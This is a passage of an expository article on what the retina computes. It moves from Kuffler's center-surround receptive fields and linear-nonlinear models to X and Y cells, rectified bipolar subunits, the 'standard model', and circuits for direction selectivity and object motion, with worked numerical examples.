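# What the Retina Computes Beyond Edges and Center-Surround Filtering

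## The retina and the center-surround filter

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue that lines the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them in a few layers of cells, and sends the result to the brain along the optic nerve. In the usual textbook account, each output cell compares the light at one small spot with the light just around it, so the optic nerve carries a picture of local contrast, strong at edges and weak over plain areas. On this account, the retina mostly formats the image, and the brain does the harder work of interpreting it.

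Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, compare the textbook picture of the retina as a center-surround filter with a rival account, in which the output cells pick out a few specific features of the scene and discard much of the rest. Both accounts go back to the 1950s. Roska and Meister expected a compromise in which a few kinds of output cell fit the textbook picture and many others do not. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, remarks that the textbook picture is still popular among people who study the later stages of vision.

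In a well-known estimate of the brain's computing power, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a bank of simple filters and scaled up to the whole brain. If the retina does much more than filter, his starting figure may be too low.

### Cells, layers and signals

The retina has five classes of neuron. Photoreceptors respond to light. Bipolar cells carry the photoreceptors' signals inward to the ganglion cells, whose axons (long output fibers) form the optic nerve. The other two classes mainly carry signals sideways. Horizontal cells connect photoreceptors and bipolar cells with their neighbors, and amacrine cells do the same for bipolar and ganglion cells, deeper in the retina.

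The retina's cell bodies lie in three layers, separated by two layers of synapses (the contacts between neurons). The outermost layer of cell bodies contains the photoreceptors, the middle one contains the horizontal, bipolar and most amacrine cells, and the innermost contains the ganglion cells and some amacrine cells. *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina* describes how light enters on the ganglion cell side and crosses all the other layers before the photoreceptors absorb it.

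A human eye has about 100 million photoreceptors. Curcio and colleagues mapped eight retinas from seven people in *Human photoreceptor topography* (1990) and found an average of 92 million rods, which work in dim light, and 4.6 million cones, which work in daylight and give color vision. Higher rod counts, of 110 to 125 million, still appear in reference works such as Webvision's *Facts and Figures*. The retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, are far fewer. Curcio and Allen counted between 0.7 and 1.5 million of them in six retinas in *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina* (1990). The 16 optic nerves in *The effect of age on the nerve fiber population of the human optic nerve* (1984) had a mean of 1,244,005 fibers, or roughly one for every eighty photoreceptors.

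The number of photoreceptors feeding each ganglion cell rises steeply away from the fovea, the small patch at the center of gaze where vision is sharpest. In the fovea, very few cones feed each ganglion cell. Curcio and Allen calculated that there may be enough ganglion cells to give each closely packed cone there two lines to the brain, one for brightening and one for dimming. Elsewhere, many photoreceptors feed one ganglion cell, so the retina has to combine their signals.

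Most of that combining happens without spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses that neurons send down axons. Photoreceptors, horizontal cells and bipolar cells use graded signals, voltages that vary smoothly with their input. According to Meister, the main exceptions are ganglion cells and some types of amacrine cell, which fire spikes. Most models of the retina are designed to predict the firing rate of a ganglion cell.

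The retina begins to separate brightening from dimming at the synapse from photoreceptor to bipolar cell. Light lowers a photoreceptor's voltage. OFF bipolar cells follow that change, so their voltage falls in light and rises in darkness. ON bipolar cells invert it, so their voltage rises in light. The bipolar cells that excite a ganglion cell determine its preference. An ON response is a rise in firing when light appears, and an OFF response is a rise when light disappears.

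### The receptive field, from frog to cat

The physiologist Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibers of the frog's optic nerve while moving a small spot of light over the retina. The spot could trigger spikes in a fiber only within one region, which Hartline called the receptive field. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) recounts that he found three types of fiber: ON, OFF, and ON-OFF, which fires briefly when the light turns on and again when it turns off. In all three, sensitivity was highest in the middle of the field and fell toward the edge.

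In 1953 two studies found that the parts of a receptive field can work against each other. Horace Barlow, also working on frogs, saw that OFF cells add up dimming over their field, with less weight farther from the center. But in ON-OFF cells, turning on a light in the far periphery reduced the burst produced by a light in the center. Lettvin and colleagues interpreted this as a measurement of unequal lighting within the field.

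The other study, Kuffler's *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina* (1953), was in cats. Kuffler left the eye's own optics in place, touched a fine platinum-iridium electrode to a ganglion cell and moved a spot of light 0.2 mm wide across the retina. In one cell, light near the electrode tip gave a pure ON response. The same flash half a millimeter away gave a pure OFF response, and at a point in between the cell fired both when the light came on and when it went off. Most cells had an ON center with an OFF ring around it or the reverse, though the regions were often ragged and some fields had gaps. The fields measured 0.8 to 2.0 mm across, about 3 to 8 degrees of the cat's view.

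Kuffler then used two spots at once. A spot in the center of an ON-center cell's receptive field, shown alone, drove firing while it was lit, and a spot 0.6 mm away in the surround drove firing when it went off. When he flashed them together, the central spot suppressed the OFF response, and the ON response weakened slightly. With a dimmer central spot and a brighter outer one, the ON response vanished instead. When both spots were strong, each weakened the other's response. Stray light inside the eye could have produced a false effect, so Kuffler also superimposed the two beams, and their effects added.

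These experiments changed the meaning of "receptive field." Hartline had used the term for the region where light makes the cell fire. Kuffler proposed including every area that can raise or lower the cell's activity, even one that never triggers a spike by itself, and this broader definition is now standard.

The antagonism comes from cells that carry signals sideways. Photoreceptors excite horizontal cells, which spread the signal and inhibit nearby photoreceptors, so light on one patch weakens the signal from the patches next to it. Bipolar cells therefore already have a center and a surround of opposite sign. In *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina*, Kramer and Davenport (2015) considered three candidates for the signal that inhibits the photoreceptors (the transmitter GABA, protons, and a direct electrical effect) and judged the question unsolved. Amacrine cells, especially the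 wide-field types, add more inhibition in the inner retina, as the review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* (2025) describes.

### The filter as a formula

A center-surround filter is a set of weights on the light in the receptive field, with one sign in the middle and the opposite sign in the ring around it. The usual smooth version subtracts a broad bell curve from a narrow one. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* gives it as

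S(x) = k_c · exp(−x² / 2r_c²) − k_s · exp(−x² / 2r_s²),

where S(x) is the sensitivity at distance x from the middle of the field, k_c and k_s set the strength of center and surround, and r_c and r_s set their widths, with r_c smaller than r_s. On a flat retina the two parts cancel exactly under even light when k_c·r_c² = k_s·r_s². A surround three times as wide as the center then needs only a ninth of its peak strength.

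To get from weights to spikes one needs one more step, and the standard recipe is the linear-nonlinear or LN model:

r = N(K·S)

Here S is the stimulus, not the sensitivity curve above. It is a long list of numbers giving the light at every point of the image, now and over the recent past. K is the filter, a list of the same length with a weight for each place and delay. The dot product K·S multiplies each entry of S by the matching entry of K and adds up the products, giving a single number. With x for place, t for the present moment and τ for the delay, K·S = Σ K(x,τ)·S(x,t−τ), summed over all x and τ. N is a fixed curve that turns that number into r, the firing rate in spikes per second.

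The model needs N, the curve that converts the weighted sum into a firing rate, because a cell cannot fire fewer than zero spikes and has a maximum firing rate. N adds no selectivity, since two images with the same weighted sum produce the same firing rate whatever the shape of the curve. Roska and Meister therefore say that the filter alone determines what a cell signals and that N affects only how the cell signals it.

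### A worked example

Suppose an ON cell in a one-dimensional retina sums the light at three neighboring places, with weights −1, +2, and −1. N is zero for negative sums and twice the sum for positive ones, so a sum of 10 gives 20 spikes per second. An OFF cell in the same spot has the opposite weights, +1, −2, and +1, and the same N. Light is in arbitrary units.

| Stimulus | Light at the three places | Sum for the ON cell | ON cell (spikes/s) | OFF cell (spikes/s) |
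|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, dim | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform, bright | 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, center just on the bright side | 10, 20, 20 | +10 | 20 | 0 |
| Edge, center just on the dark side | 10, 10, 20 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Flickering spot in the center, bright phase | 10, 20, 10 | +20 | 40 | 0 |
| Flickering spot in the center, dark phase | 10, 0, 10 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| Flickering spot in the surround, bright phase | 20, 10, 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
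| Flickering spot in the surround, dark phase | 0, 10, 10 | +10 | 20 | 0 |

Doubling the uniform light does not change the cells' responses. An ON cell fires when it is just to the bright side of an edge, and an OFF cell fires when it is just to the dark side. Cells further away receive even light and stay silent. A flickering spot in the center makes the ON and OFF cells fire alternately. When the spot is in the surround instead, the ON cell fires when the light dims. The last two rows match what Kuffler saw in cats.

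The weights so far cover only space, so the model cell would fire at a steady edge forever, whereas many real cells would stop. The response fades if the present moment has a weight of +1 and the previous moment a weight of −1, each multiplied by the spatial weights. When the edge in the third row appears on a previously uniform screen, the sum jumps from 0 to 10 and the ON cell fires at 20 spikes per second. One moment later, the sum is 10 − 10 = 0 and the cell stops firing. The flickering spot keeps driving both cells because it keeps changing.

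Center-surround cells stay completely silent under even light only in the idealized case. Most of Kuffler's cells fired at least a brief burst when light covered the whole retina, which means their centers and surrounds did not cancel exactly.

Neighboring points in a natural scene tend to be about equally bright, so subtracting the surround removes what the brain could have guessed and saves capacity in the narrow optic nerve. This idea, called efficient coding, explains why the surround inhibits, why steady signals fade and why signals split into ON and OFF. But as Meister points out, it requires only two types of ganglion cell, one ON and one OFF, and the retina has dozens.

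### Three things the filter cannot do

Each of the following limits comes from the form of the equation, so a better choice of weights does not remove it.

A center-surround filter cannot respond to a rearrangement of light that leaves its weighted sum unchanged. For example, an ON cell with a center two places wide could have weights −1, +1, +1, −1. If the light is 10, 20, 0, 10, the sum is −10 + 20 + 0 − 10 = 0. Swapping the bright and dark halves of the center gives 10, 0, 20, 10, which is a very different picture, but the sum is still 0. In general, if K is the set of weights and S is the light, any change D with K·D = 0 gives K·(S + D) = K·S, so the firing rate stays the same. Such changes are common because a filter with four weights turns four numbers into one, which leaves three independent kinds of change that don't affect its output.

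Some ganglion cells do behave this way. Roska and Meister cite the X cells of the cat, in which a brightening in one part of the field can cancel a dimming in another. The midget cells of the primate fovea get most of their excitation from a single cone through one bipolar cell, so they can hardly compute anything more elaborate. A simple test for cells that don't fit the model is to swap the two halves of the stimulus and then swap them back. If the first swap raises the weighted sum, the second must lower it by the same amount. A cell that fires an equally prompt burst at both swaps therefore cannot be described by an LN model, provided that N only rises.

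The filter cannot change its weights in response to earlier light. K includes weights on past light, so earlier light contributes to the output, but a given flash adds the same amount to the sum whether it follows a minute of darkness or a minute of glare. In the real retina, Meister notes, the relation between input and output shifts over periods from tenths of a second to a day, and adaptation in the photoreceptors alone can change sensitivity by many factors of ten.

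The surround changes with the light level. The review *Dopamine-Mediated Circadian and Light/Dark-Adaptive Modulation of Chemical and Electrical Synapses* reports that in cats it is strongest after steady bright light and almost gone after about 30 minutes in the dark. Kuffler had seen what looks like the opposite. On a brighter background the surround's own responses disappeared first, and a dim background or a few minutes of darkness brought them back. The two observations may be compatible, because Kuffler was looking for spikes set off by small test spots, and a spot of given strength stands out less against a bright background. Spots in the surround could therefore set off no spikes even though the surround still inhibited the center. Either way, one K does not describe the cell in both conditions. A modeler can fit a new filter for each light level, but then something outside the model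 has to choose among them.

**An LN model cannot compare motion in two places**, although it does respond when a moving edge crosses the filter's center. Suppose a cell should fire when the texture in its center moves alone and stay silent when the surrounding texture moves too, as happens whenever the eye turns. An LN model can only add the contributions of the center and the surround. If light is measured as the difference from average brightness, the moving center might contribute +10 at some moment and the moving surround −10. The sum is 0, and the cell is correctly silent. Swapping light and dark in the surround's texture, without changing its motion, flips the surround's contribution to +10. The sum becomes 20, and with the N of the worked example the cell fires at 40 spikes per second. This happens because the weights respond to the pattern of light and dark, and the same movement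 can occur with any pattern. To compare the two motions, a circuit must first turn each one into a signal that does not depend on which parts are light and which are dark. An LN model has no stage for this because it takes one weighted sum over the whole field.

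## Nonlinear summing inside the receptive field

Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat*, ran a test much like the swap test for a single filter. Some of their cells behaved like single filters, but most did not. Efforts to explain the cells that did not led to the model that many retina researchers now start from.

### X cells and Y cells

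Enroth-Cugell and Robson recorded from 128 optic tract fibers in 13 anesthetized cats. They switched between a plain screen and a grating of parallel light and dark stripes with the same average brightness. When the middle of a cell's receptive field lay on the border between a light stripe and a dark one, the grating brightened half the field by as much as it dimmed the other half. The 25 cells they named X cells did not respond in that position. The other 103, the Y cells, fired both when the grating appeared and when it vanished.

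An X cell's silent position stayed the same when the experimenters changed the contrast or the overall brightness. If the photoreceptors' signals had not been proportional to light, brightening and dimming might have canceled at one setting but not at another. Enroth-Cugell and Robson concluded that an X cell adds up signals proportional to the light. Its firing grew roughly with the square root of contrast, so an X cell is close to an LN model. A difference of two bell curves fitted the sensitivity of all 21 X cells they measured across a range of stripe widths.

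Hochstein and Shapley (1976), in *Linear and Nonlinear Spatial Subunits in Y Cat Retinal Ganglion Cells*, studied what makes Y cells different. They left the grating on and reversed its contrast, so that light stripes turned dark and dark stripes light, often at four full cycles per second. With broad stripes, part of a Y cell's response rose and fell once per cycle and vanished at certain grating positions, much like an X cell's response. With narrow stripes, only another part remained, in which the cell fired twice per cycle, once at each reversal, and about equally wherever the stripes were. As in the swap test, an LN model whose curve only rises cannot produce this response, called frequency doubling.

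Stripes too narrow for the cell's center to resolve still produced the doubled response, so its source had to be smaller than the center. The response also came from a wide area. When Hochstein and Shapley hid the middle of the grating behind a blank strip 3 degrees high, the response to narrow stripes fell by only 30 percent. When they showed the same stripes only through a 3-degree window over the center, the response disappeared. A single mechanism cannot both cover a wide area and resolve fine detail, so they proposed that a Y cell has an ordinary center and surround plus many small subunits spread over both, each about a third the size of the center.

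### Why rectification has to come first

Suppose a cell has two subunits, one under a stripe turning light and one under a stripe turning dark. Their signals are +1 and −1, and the values swap at the next reversal. Rectification turns any negative signal into 0.

| Stimulus | Subunit A | Subunit B | Plain sum | Add, then rectify | Rectify, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grating reverses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
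| Grating reverses back | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole field brightens | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole field dims | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A cell that adds the unrectified signals gets 0 at both reversals. Rectifying the sum afterward still gives 0, because +1 and −1 have already canceled. If each subunit's signal is rectified first, the sum is 1 at every reversal and the cell fires twice per cycle. The last two rows are the same whether rectification comes before or after summing, so an experimenter who used only large uniform spots would never notice the difference.

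The same arithmetic explains what Enroth-Cugell and Robson saw when they drifted a grating across the receptive field. X cells fired in time with the passing stripes but kept the same average rate, while the average rate of Y cells rose. As the stripes move, different subunits of a Y cell become active at different moments, and no negative signals offset them, so their total stays above zero.

Squaring each signal would also prevent cancellation, since (+1)² + (−1)² = 2, but doubling the contrast would then quadruple the response. With rectification, the response would only double. Hochstein and Shapley found that the frequency-doubled response grew in proportion to contrast, as rectification predicts, until it leveled off at a contrast of 0.15 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also placed two bars in the outer part of a Y cell's receptive field. Each bar alone triggered mainly one burst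 per cycle, when it went dark. When one bar brightened as the other dimmed, the cell fired two bursts per cycle, almost exactly the sum of the separate responses, so brightening one bar did not suppress the burst from dimming the other.

### The standard model

Meister calls the rectified subunit model the standard model of the retina. It starts with the bipolar cells, each of which filters its own small part of the image:

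B_i(x,t) = Σ K_i(x′−x, t′−t) · S(x′,t′)

B_i(x,t) is the signal at time t of a bipolar cell of type i at position x. S is the light, K_i is the filter for that cell type, and the sum runs over all positions x′ and times t′ (Meister uses an integral). This is the same calculation as K·S in the LN model, applied to a smaller patch. K_i includes the bipolar cell's surround and gives more weight to changes than to steady light.

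A ganglion cell of type j then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells:

G_j(x,t) = Σ w_ji(x′−x) · N_ji(B_i(x′,t))

This sum runs over bipolar cell types and positions. N_ji is the curve describing the synapse, usually a rectifier or an S-shaped curve, and w_ji is the weight of a bipolar cell at a given distance. G can be a firing rate or a current that another formula converts into spikes.

Removing the curve shows how much depends on it. If N(B) = B, then

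G = Σ w·(K·S) = (Σ w·K)·S.

The term in brackets is a single filter, so a hundred bipolar cells would compute no more than one filter could. In Meister's account, X cells get their input through nearly linear bipolar synapses and Y cells through rectifying ones, so one set of equations can describe both.

Some responses also require inhibition from amacrine cells. These pool bipolar signals just as ganglion cells do, with their own weights u and curves L:

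A_k(x,t) = Σ u_ki(x′−x) · L_ki(B_i(x′,t))

Their output passes through another curve, M, and joins the ganglion cell's total:

G_j(x,t) = Σ w_ji(x′−x) · N_ji(B_i(x′,t)) + Σ v_jk(x″−x) · M_jk(A_k(x″,t))

The weights v are negative for inhibition. The amacrine route has one more synapse than the direct one, so its signal arrives slightly later. If excitation of 1 is followed by inhibition of −1, the total falls from 1 to 0 and the cell fires only briefly, even though the excitation continues. According to Meister, modelers seldom use the full equation. Many include only the bipolar inputs and assume the same curve for every synapse, although ON bipolar cells tend to have more linear outputs than OFF bipolar cells.

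### What a universal model can and cannot show

Meister points out that a layer of rectified subunits is a universal approximator. With enough subunits and the right filters, it can in principle come as close as one likes to any function of space and time. A small case with one variable shows how. Let s be the brightness of a spot, and add three rectified signals with different thresholds:

r = max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s−1) + max(0, s−2)

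The result is 0 when s is 0, rises to 1 when s is 1, and returns to 0 when s is 2 or more. This cell responds to medium brightness but not to dim or bright spots, a pattern that a curve that only rises cannot produce. The minus sign represents inhibition. Adding many such bumps with different positions and heights can approximate any smooth curve, and theorems from 1989 extend this result to many variables, such as the brightness of every pixel at every recent moment.

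This does not mean that the retina is simple. The theorems set no limit on the number of subunits, and a complicated function may need an enormous number, so a short equation can describe a very large computation. The theorems also assume a free choice of filters, whereas a real retina has about a dozen types of bipolar cell.

A good fit is also weaker evidence when a model can imitate any function, because such a model can be fitted to almost any data. Meister tells of three peer reviewers who each used the standard model to explain a newly reported retinal phenomenon, including some of its quantitative details. This suggests that the model is widely shared among researchers, but the reviewers already knew the result. A stricter test is to fix the filters and weights in advance from separate measurements. *The spatial structure of a nonlinear receptive field* (2012) came closer to this with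 a model built from the measured properties and connections of the main excitatory pathway alone. The model successfully predicted a ganglion cell's responses to a variety of spatial patterns.

### Are the subunits bipolar cells?

Hochstein and Shapley noticed that a subunit was about as large as the center of a nearby X cell, and suggested that this might be the size of one bipolar cell's receptive field. But they suspected that the rectification took place in amacrine cells. In 2001 Demb, Zaghloul and colleagues tested the two possibilities in guinea pig Y cells, in *Bipolar Cells Contribute to Nonlinear Spatial Summation*. They added tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing spikes. It silences the amacrine cells that rely on spikes, while bipolar cells keep sending graded signals.

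With the poison applied, a fine grating far from the Y cell no longer had an effect, but one over the cell's own dendrites (the branches that collect its input) still excited it at every reversal. The area that produced this response matched the cell's linear center. A bell curve fitted to the nonlinear response alone had a standard deviation of 166 micrometers, against 161 for one fitted to both responses together. The central response did not depend on acetylcholine, which certain amacrine cells release, or on feedback through the inhibitory transmitters GABA and glycine. That left rectifying synapses from bipolar cells as the likely source of the central subunits. The response to distant gratings did need spiking amacrine cells, so Hochstein and Shapley's suspicion was partly right.

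Direct recordings from bipolar cells support the same conclusion. Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, showed salamander retinas a flickering random pattern and collected the patterns that came just before a ganglion cell's spikes. Light and dark cancel within a subunit but not between subunits, so pixels in the same subunit tend to be similar in brightness before a spike. An algorithm used these similarities to divide the receptive field into patches. The team also recorded from 17 bipolar cells in the same retinas with fine electrodes. Nine had receptive fields that closely matched an inferred patch, beyond what chance would produce. The others had no matching patch, as expected, because a ganglion cell does not take input from every bipolar cell nearby.

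One type of OFF ganglion cell in these retinas had about 8 to 10 subunits, each roughly 100 micrometers across. Liu and colleagues also scrambled the model's subunits by exchanging pixels between them while keeping the rectification. The scrambled model predicted firing less accurately than the original, so the layout of the subunits matters too.

*Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* reports subunits in OFF midget cells that fit the known wiring from cones to midget bipolar cells. Foveal midget cells can still act as single filters because each receives input from only one bipolar cell.

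### Fine texture

Subunits make a ganglion cell sensitive to texture much finer than its receptive field. *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina* reports that three of four types of large ganglion cell responded to reversing stripes only about 30 micrometers wide, a tenth of the width of the receptive field center. The fourth, a slow OFF type, showed little sign of fine subunits, so even closely related cells can add up light differently.

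Light and dark stripes can still cancel within a subunit. Each subunit adds light linearly over its own patch before rectification, so its sum is 0 when the patch contains both a light and a dark stripe. This is why the response fades when the stripes become too narrow.

A Y cell also loses information that an X cell keeps. Gollisch and Meister note in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* that a Y cell responds to shifting texture almost regardless of its direction or the positions of its light and dark parts. Two Y cells with different patterns in their receptive fields can therefore fire in the same way if the patterns move together, and the retina's motion circuits use this property.

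### The time of the first spike

Some ganglion cells fire a short burst whether their receptive field brightens or darkens, so the number of spikes may indicate little about which occurred. Gollisch and Meister reported in 2008 that the timing of the first spike distinguishes the two changes. Cells over a dark region of a new image fire early, cells over a bright region fire late, and cells whose fields contain both fire in between.

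In the standard model, such a cell adds rectified input from both ON and OFF bipolar cells, with the ON signal arriving later. Meister attributes the delay to the receptors that ON bipolar cells use to detect the photoreceptors' signal, which are probably slower than those of OFF bipolar cells. Without rectification, equal ON and OFF inputs would largely cancel.

An example with invented numbers shows how the delay can encode the image. Suppose OFF input begins 40 milliseconds after the image appears and ON input begins after 60. Each input grows by 1 unit every 10 milliseconds if its preferred region, dark for OFF and bright for ON, fills the whole field, and half as fast if that region fills half the field. The cell fires when the total reaches 1 unit. It therefore fires at 50 milliseconds if the field is dark and at 70 if it is bright. If the field is half dark and half bright, the OFF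 input alone takes 20 milliseconds to reach 1 unit, so the cell fires at 60.

Cells along a border between light and dark therefore fire at about the same time, after the early group and before the late one. The first spikes from a population of such cells can outline the image without a count of the spikes that follow.

### Simplifications and exceptions

The standard model applies the same rule everywhere on the retina, but in primates the receptive fields of a given ganglion cell type are larger and sparser farther from the fovea. Experimenters often avoid this problem by recording from a small patch, and modelers can let the filters vary with position.

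Another simplification is that the curves are static, so the same input to a synapse always gives the same output. Real synapses can weaken or strengthen with recent use. The basic equations also put all the timing into the bipolar cell's filter. Meister argues that this is reasonable because photoreceptors are by far the slowest cells in the retina, but reproducing some effects requires extra delays or synapses that weaken with use.

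The model treats each bipolar or amacrine cell as a point that sends the same signal to all its targets. But an amacrine cell can inhibit one terminal of a bipolar cell without affecting the others, so the bipolar cell may send different signals to different targets. The starburst amacrine cell, which helps ganglion cells detect the direction of motion, seems to compute separately in each segment of its dendrites. A modeler can treat each terminal or segment as another subunit without changing the form of the equations, but the model then has more computing units than cells.

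The most serious challenge is to the assumption that the first stage is linear. In *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells*, Schreyer and Gollisch (2021) recorded from salamander bipolar cells while presenting spots divided into light and dark parts that swapped places. Some cells barely responded, as a linear filter should. Others became more active at both swaps, as Y cells do. An LN model explained 68 to 97 percent of the variation in the cells' voltage when the whole screen flickered uniformly, but 13 to 83 percent when the flicker was finely patterned. The model fit worst for the cells with the strongest nonlinear summing, which have subunits of their own.

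*Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar effect in macaques to the cones. At high contrast, a cone responds more strongly to dimming than to equal brightening, so the effects of light and dark stripes already fail to cancel before the bipolar cells pass on their signals. Reversing gratings produced frequency doubling in horizontal and bipolar cells, about half as strong as in ganglion cells. In horizontal cells, the doubling appeared with bars only 10 to 20 micrometers wide, close to the spacing of the cones. One photograph of a bright branch against a darker background was brighter than average overall, yet it changed a horizontal cell's voltage in the direction that dimming normally does, because the many slightly dark pixels outweighed the few very bright ones.

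Raval and colleagues could not measure how much of a ganglion cell's nonlinear summing begins in the cones and how much at the bipolar synapses, because the two have similar effects. The location matters because nonlinear steps in the cones affect every pathway downstream, while those at a bipolar synapse affect only the cells it feeds. The location also changes what a circuit can compute. Suppose a cell receives an excitatory signal of −1 and subtracts an inhibitory signal of −2. Subtracting first gives −1 − (−2) = 1, which a rectifier lets through. Rectifying each signal first gives 0 − 0 = 0, and the cell stays silent.

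## Detecting motion of several kinds

A Y cell fires when a texture shifts inside its receptive field, which makes it look like a motion detector. But it also fires when a grating reverses its contrast in place and nothing moves. "Motion detection" can mean at least four different things:

- responding to any change of light over time
- responding to motion in one direction but not in the opposite one
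- responding to an object that moves relative to its background
- responding to an object that approaches

A simple temporal filter is enough only for the first. It compares the light at a point with the light there a moment earlier, so it responds to any change, whether an edge passed over the point or a lamp flickered. The other three depend on how changes at different places relate to each other.

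An LN model can produce a limited form of direction selectivity if its filter has different delays at different places. Suppose the cell adds the light at two points, with the signal from the left point delayed by one moment. When a light dot moves right, the +1 signals from the two points arrive together and sum to 2. When it moves left, they arrive separately, so the sum never exceeds 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the cell fires only when the light dot moves right. But a dark dot moving right gives −2, so the cell stays silent. Many direction-selective cells in the retina respond to both light and dark objects, so they need a different mechanism.

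### Direction of motion

In *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, Barlow and Levick (1965) studied ganglion cells that fire vigorously when a spot crosses the receptive field in one direction and do not fire when it crosses in the opposite direction. Some of these cells respond selectively even when the spot travels only a tenth of the field's width. Barlow and Levick proposed that delayed inhibition from one side produces this selectivity.

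Suppose A and B are neighboring points, with B to the right of A. Light at A immediately excites a small part of the ganglion cell. Light at B inhibits the same part, starting 30 milliseconds later and lasting 50. If a spot moves from A to B in 30 milliseconds, the excitation comes as it leaves A and the inhibition lasts from 60 to 110 milliseconds after that, too late to cancel the excitation. If the spot moves from B to A at the same speed, the inhibition lasts from 30 to 80 milliseconds after it leaves B and the excitation comes at 30, so the two cancel. If the spot takes 100 milliseconds to go from B to A, the excitation comes after the inhibition has ended, and the cell fires for motion in both directions. The timing of the inhibition therefore limits the speeds at which the scheme works.

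Roska and Meister list two requirements besides the sideways offset and the delay. The combined input has to pass a threshold, so that excitation left by incomplete cancellation does not trigger spikes. The comparison also has to happen separately in many small parts of the receptive field, or movement across a tenth of the field would not be enough to make the cell respond. They assign both steps to separate stretches of the ganglion cell's dendrites, each of which can fire its own small spike.

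The inhibition comes from the starburst amacrine cell, whose dendrites spread from the cell body like the spokes of a wheel. In mice, as *Dendritic mGluR2 and perisomatic Kv3 signaling regulate dendritic computation* (2024) describes, the inner two thirds of each dendrite receive most of the input, and the outer third releases the transmitters GABA and acetylcholine. Each dendrite responds more strongly to motion from the cell body toward its tip than to motion the other way, so a single starburst cell sends out different signals on different sides.

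Selective wiring passes this preference on to ganglion cells. According to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, each quadrant of a starburst cell mainly inhibits ganglion cells that prefer the direction opposite to its own. A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion therefore gets most of its starburst inhibition from dendrites that point left. The bodies of those starburst cells lie to its right, so leftward motion reaches them first, moves outward along the dendrites, and causes strong inhibition as it arrives at the ganglion cell's inputs. This is close to what Barlow and Levick proposed. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* (2023) recounts that when experimenters destroyed the starburst cells in mice and rabbits, the ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity.

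Researchers still disagree about how a starburst dendrite comes to favor outward motion, and how much that preference contributes. One idea is that bipolar cells near the cell body respond more slowly than those near the tip. Suppose the inner input takes 60 milliseconds to arrive, the outer one takes 20, and a spot needs 40 milliseconds to travel between them. If the spot moves outward, both inputs arrive at 60 milliseconds and add together, but if it moves inward, they arrive at 20 and 100 milliseconds and do not.

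*Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* (2023) tested whether such timing differences could still help when a stimulus covers the whole cell and signals leak between dendrites. In computer models, the best timing rules were similar to those for a single dendrite. Imaging in mice showed that the bipolar cells feeding starburst dendrites release transmitter with varied timing. *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* (2024) reports that mammalian starburst dendrites use many mechanisms at once, but that recordings from larval zebrafish show only weak selectivity.

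Meister accepts that dendrites contribute but argues that the one-sided wiring accounts for much of the effect, so a model that treats each neuron as a single point can explain most of it. Destroying starburst cells cannot show how much each contributes, because it removes both the one-sided wiring and the dendrites' own preference.

Most direction-selective cells fall into two classes. The ON-OFF class responds to light and dark edges and has four types, one each for up, down, left and right. A later stage could compute any intermediate angle from their relative firing. The ON class has three types, which respond well when the whole image slides across the retina and send signals to a part of the brain that helps steady the eyes. Motion in the surround suppresses the ON-OFF cells, most strongly when it matches the motion in the center, so these cells also respond to objects that move relative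 to their background.

### Objects that move against a background

The eye never stays still, so motion on the retina is poor evidence that anything in the world has moved. Even while a person looks steadily at one point, the image drifts over about half a degree, or some 60 cones. Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister (2003) asked in *Segregation of object and background motion in the retina* whether ganglion cells can distinguish this drift from the motion of an object.

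In one experiment, researchers projected striped gratings onto isolated salamander and rabbit retinas. A grating in a disk 800 micrometers wide, covering a cell's receptive field center, represented an object, and a second grating filling the rest of the display represented the background. Every 15 milliseconds, each grating took a random sideways step of 6.7 micrometers to imitate the eye's drift. When both gratings followed the same path, as they would if the eye drifted over a still scene, some cells were almost silent. When the paths differed, the same cells fired vigorously, although the stimulus in the center was identical.

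In salamanders, the 41 Fast OFF cells sampled showed this selectivity. In rabbits, 6 ON Brisk Transient cells and 11 ON-OFF direction-selective cells showed it, a small sample from two retinas. Other types, such as the rabbit's OFF Brisk Transient cells, responded similarly to both conditions, so only some of the retina's output channels are sensitive to object motion.

The team then enlarged the object while keeping its path different from the background's. Firing rose until the object's radius reached about 250 micrometers, the edge of the classic receptive field center, then fell as the object spread into the surround, out to about 1,000 micrometers. Strychnine, which blocks the inhibitory transmitter glycine, removed most of this decline. Swapping the black and white stripes in the center barely changed when the cells fired, a result an LN model cannot reproduce.

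### The circuit and its timing

Ölveczky and colleagues proposed that suppression depends on the timing of the motion. The amount of background motion alone cannot explain it, because the background moved equally in both conditions. In their model, rectified subunits in the center excite the ganglion cell in short bursts, mostly when the image speeds up after moving slowly. Amacrine cells collect signals from the same kind of subunit in the background and inhibit the ganglion cell in equally short bursts. To test this, the researchers moved both gratings along the same path but delayed one. The suppression disappeared unless the delay was close to zero, as expected if each burst of inhibition lasts about 100 milliseconds.

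Suppose the grating in the center makes large shifts at 0, 120 and 260 milliseconds, and a background shift blocks any excitation that occurs within 50 milliseconds of it. Both signals take time to reach the ganglion cell, but the delays can be ignored if they are equal.

| Shift in the center | Nearest shift, matching background | Result | Nearest shift, independent background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
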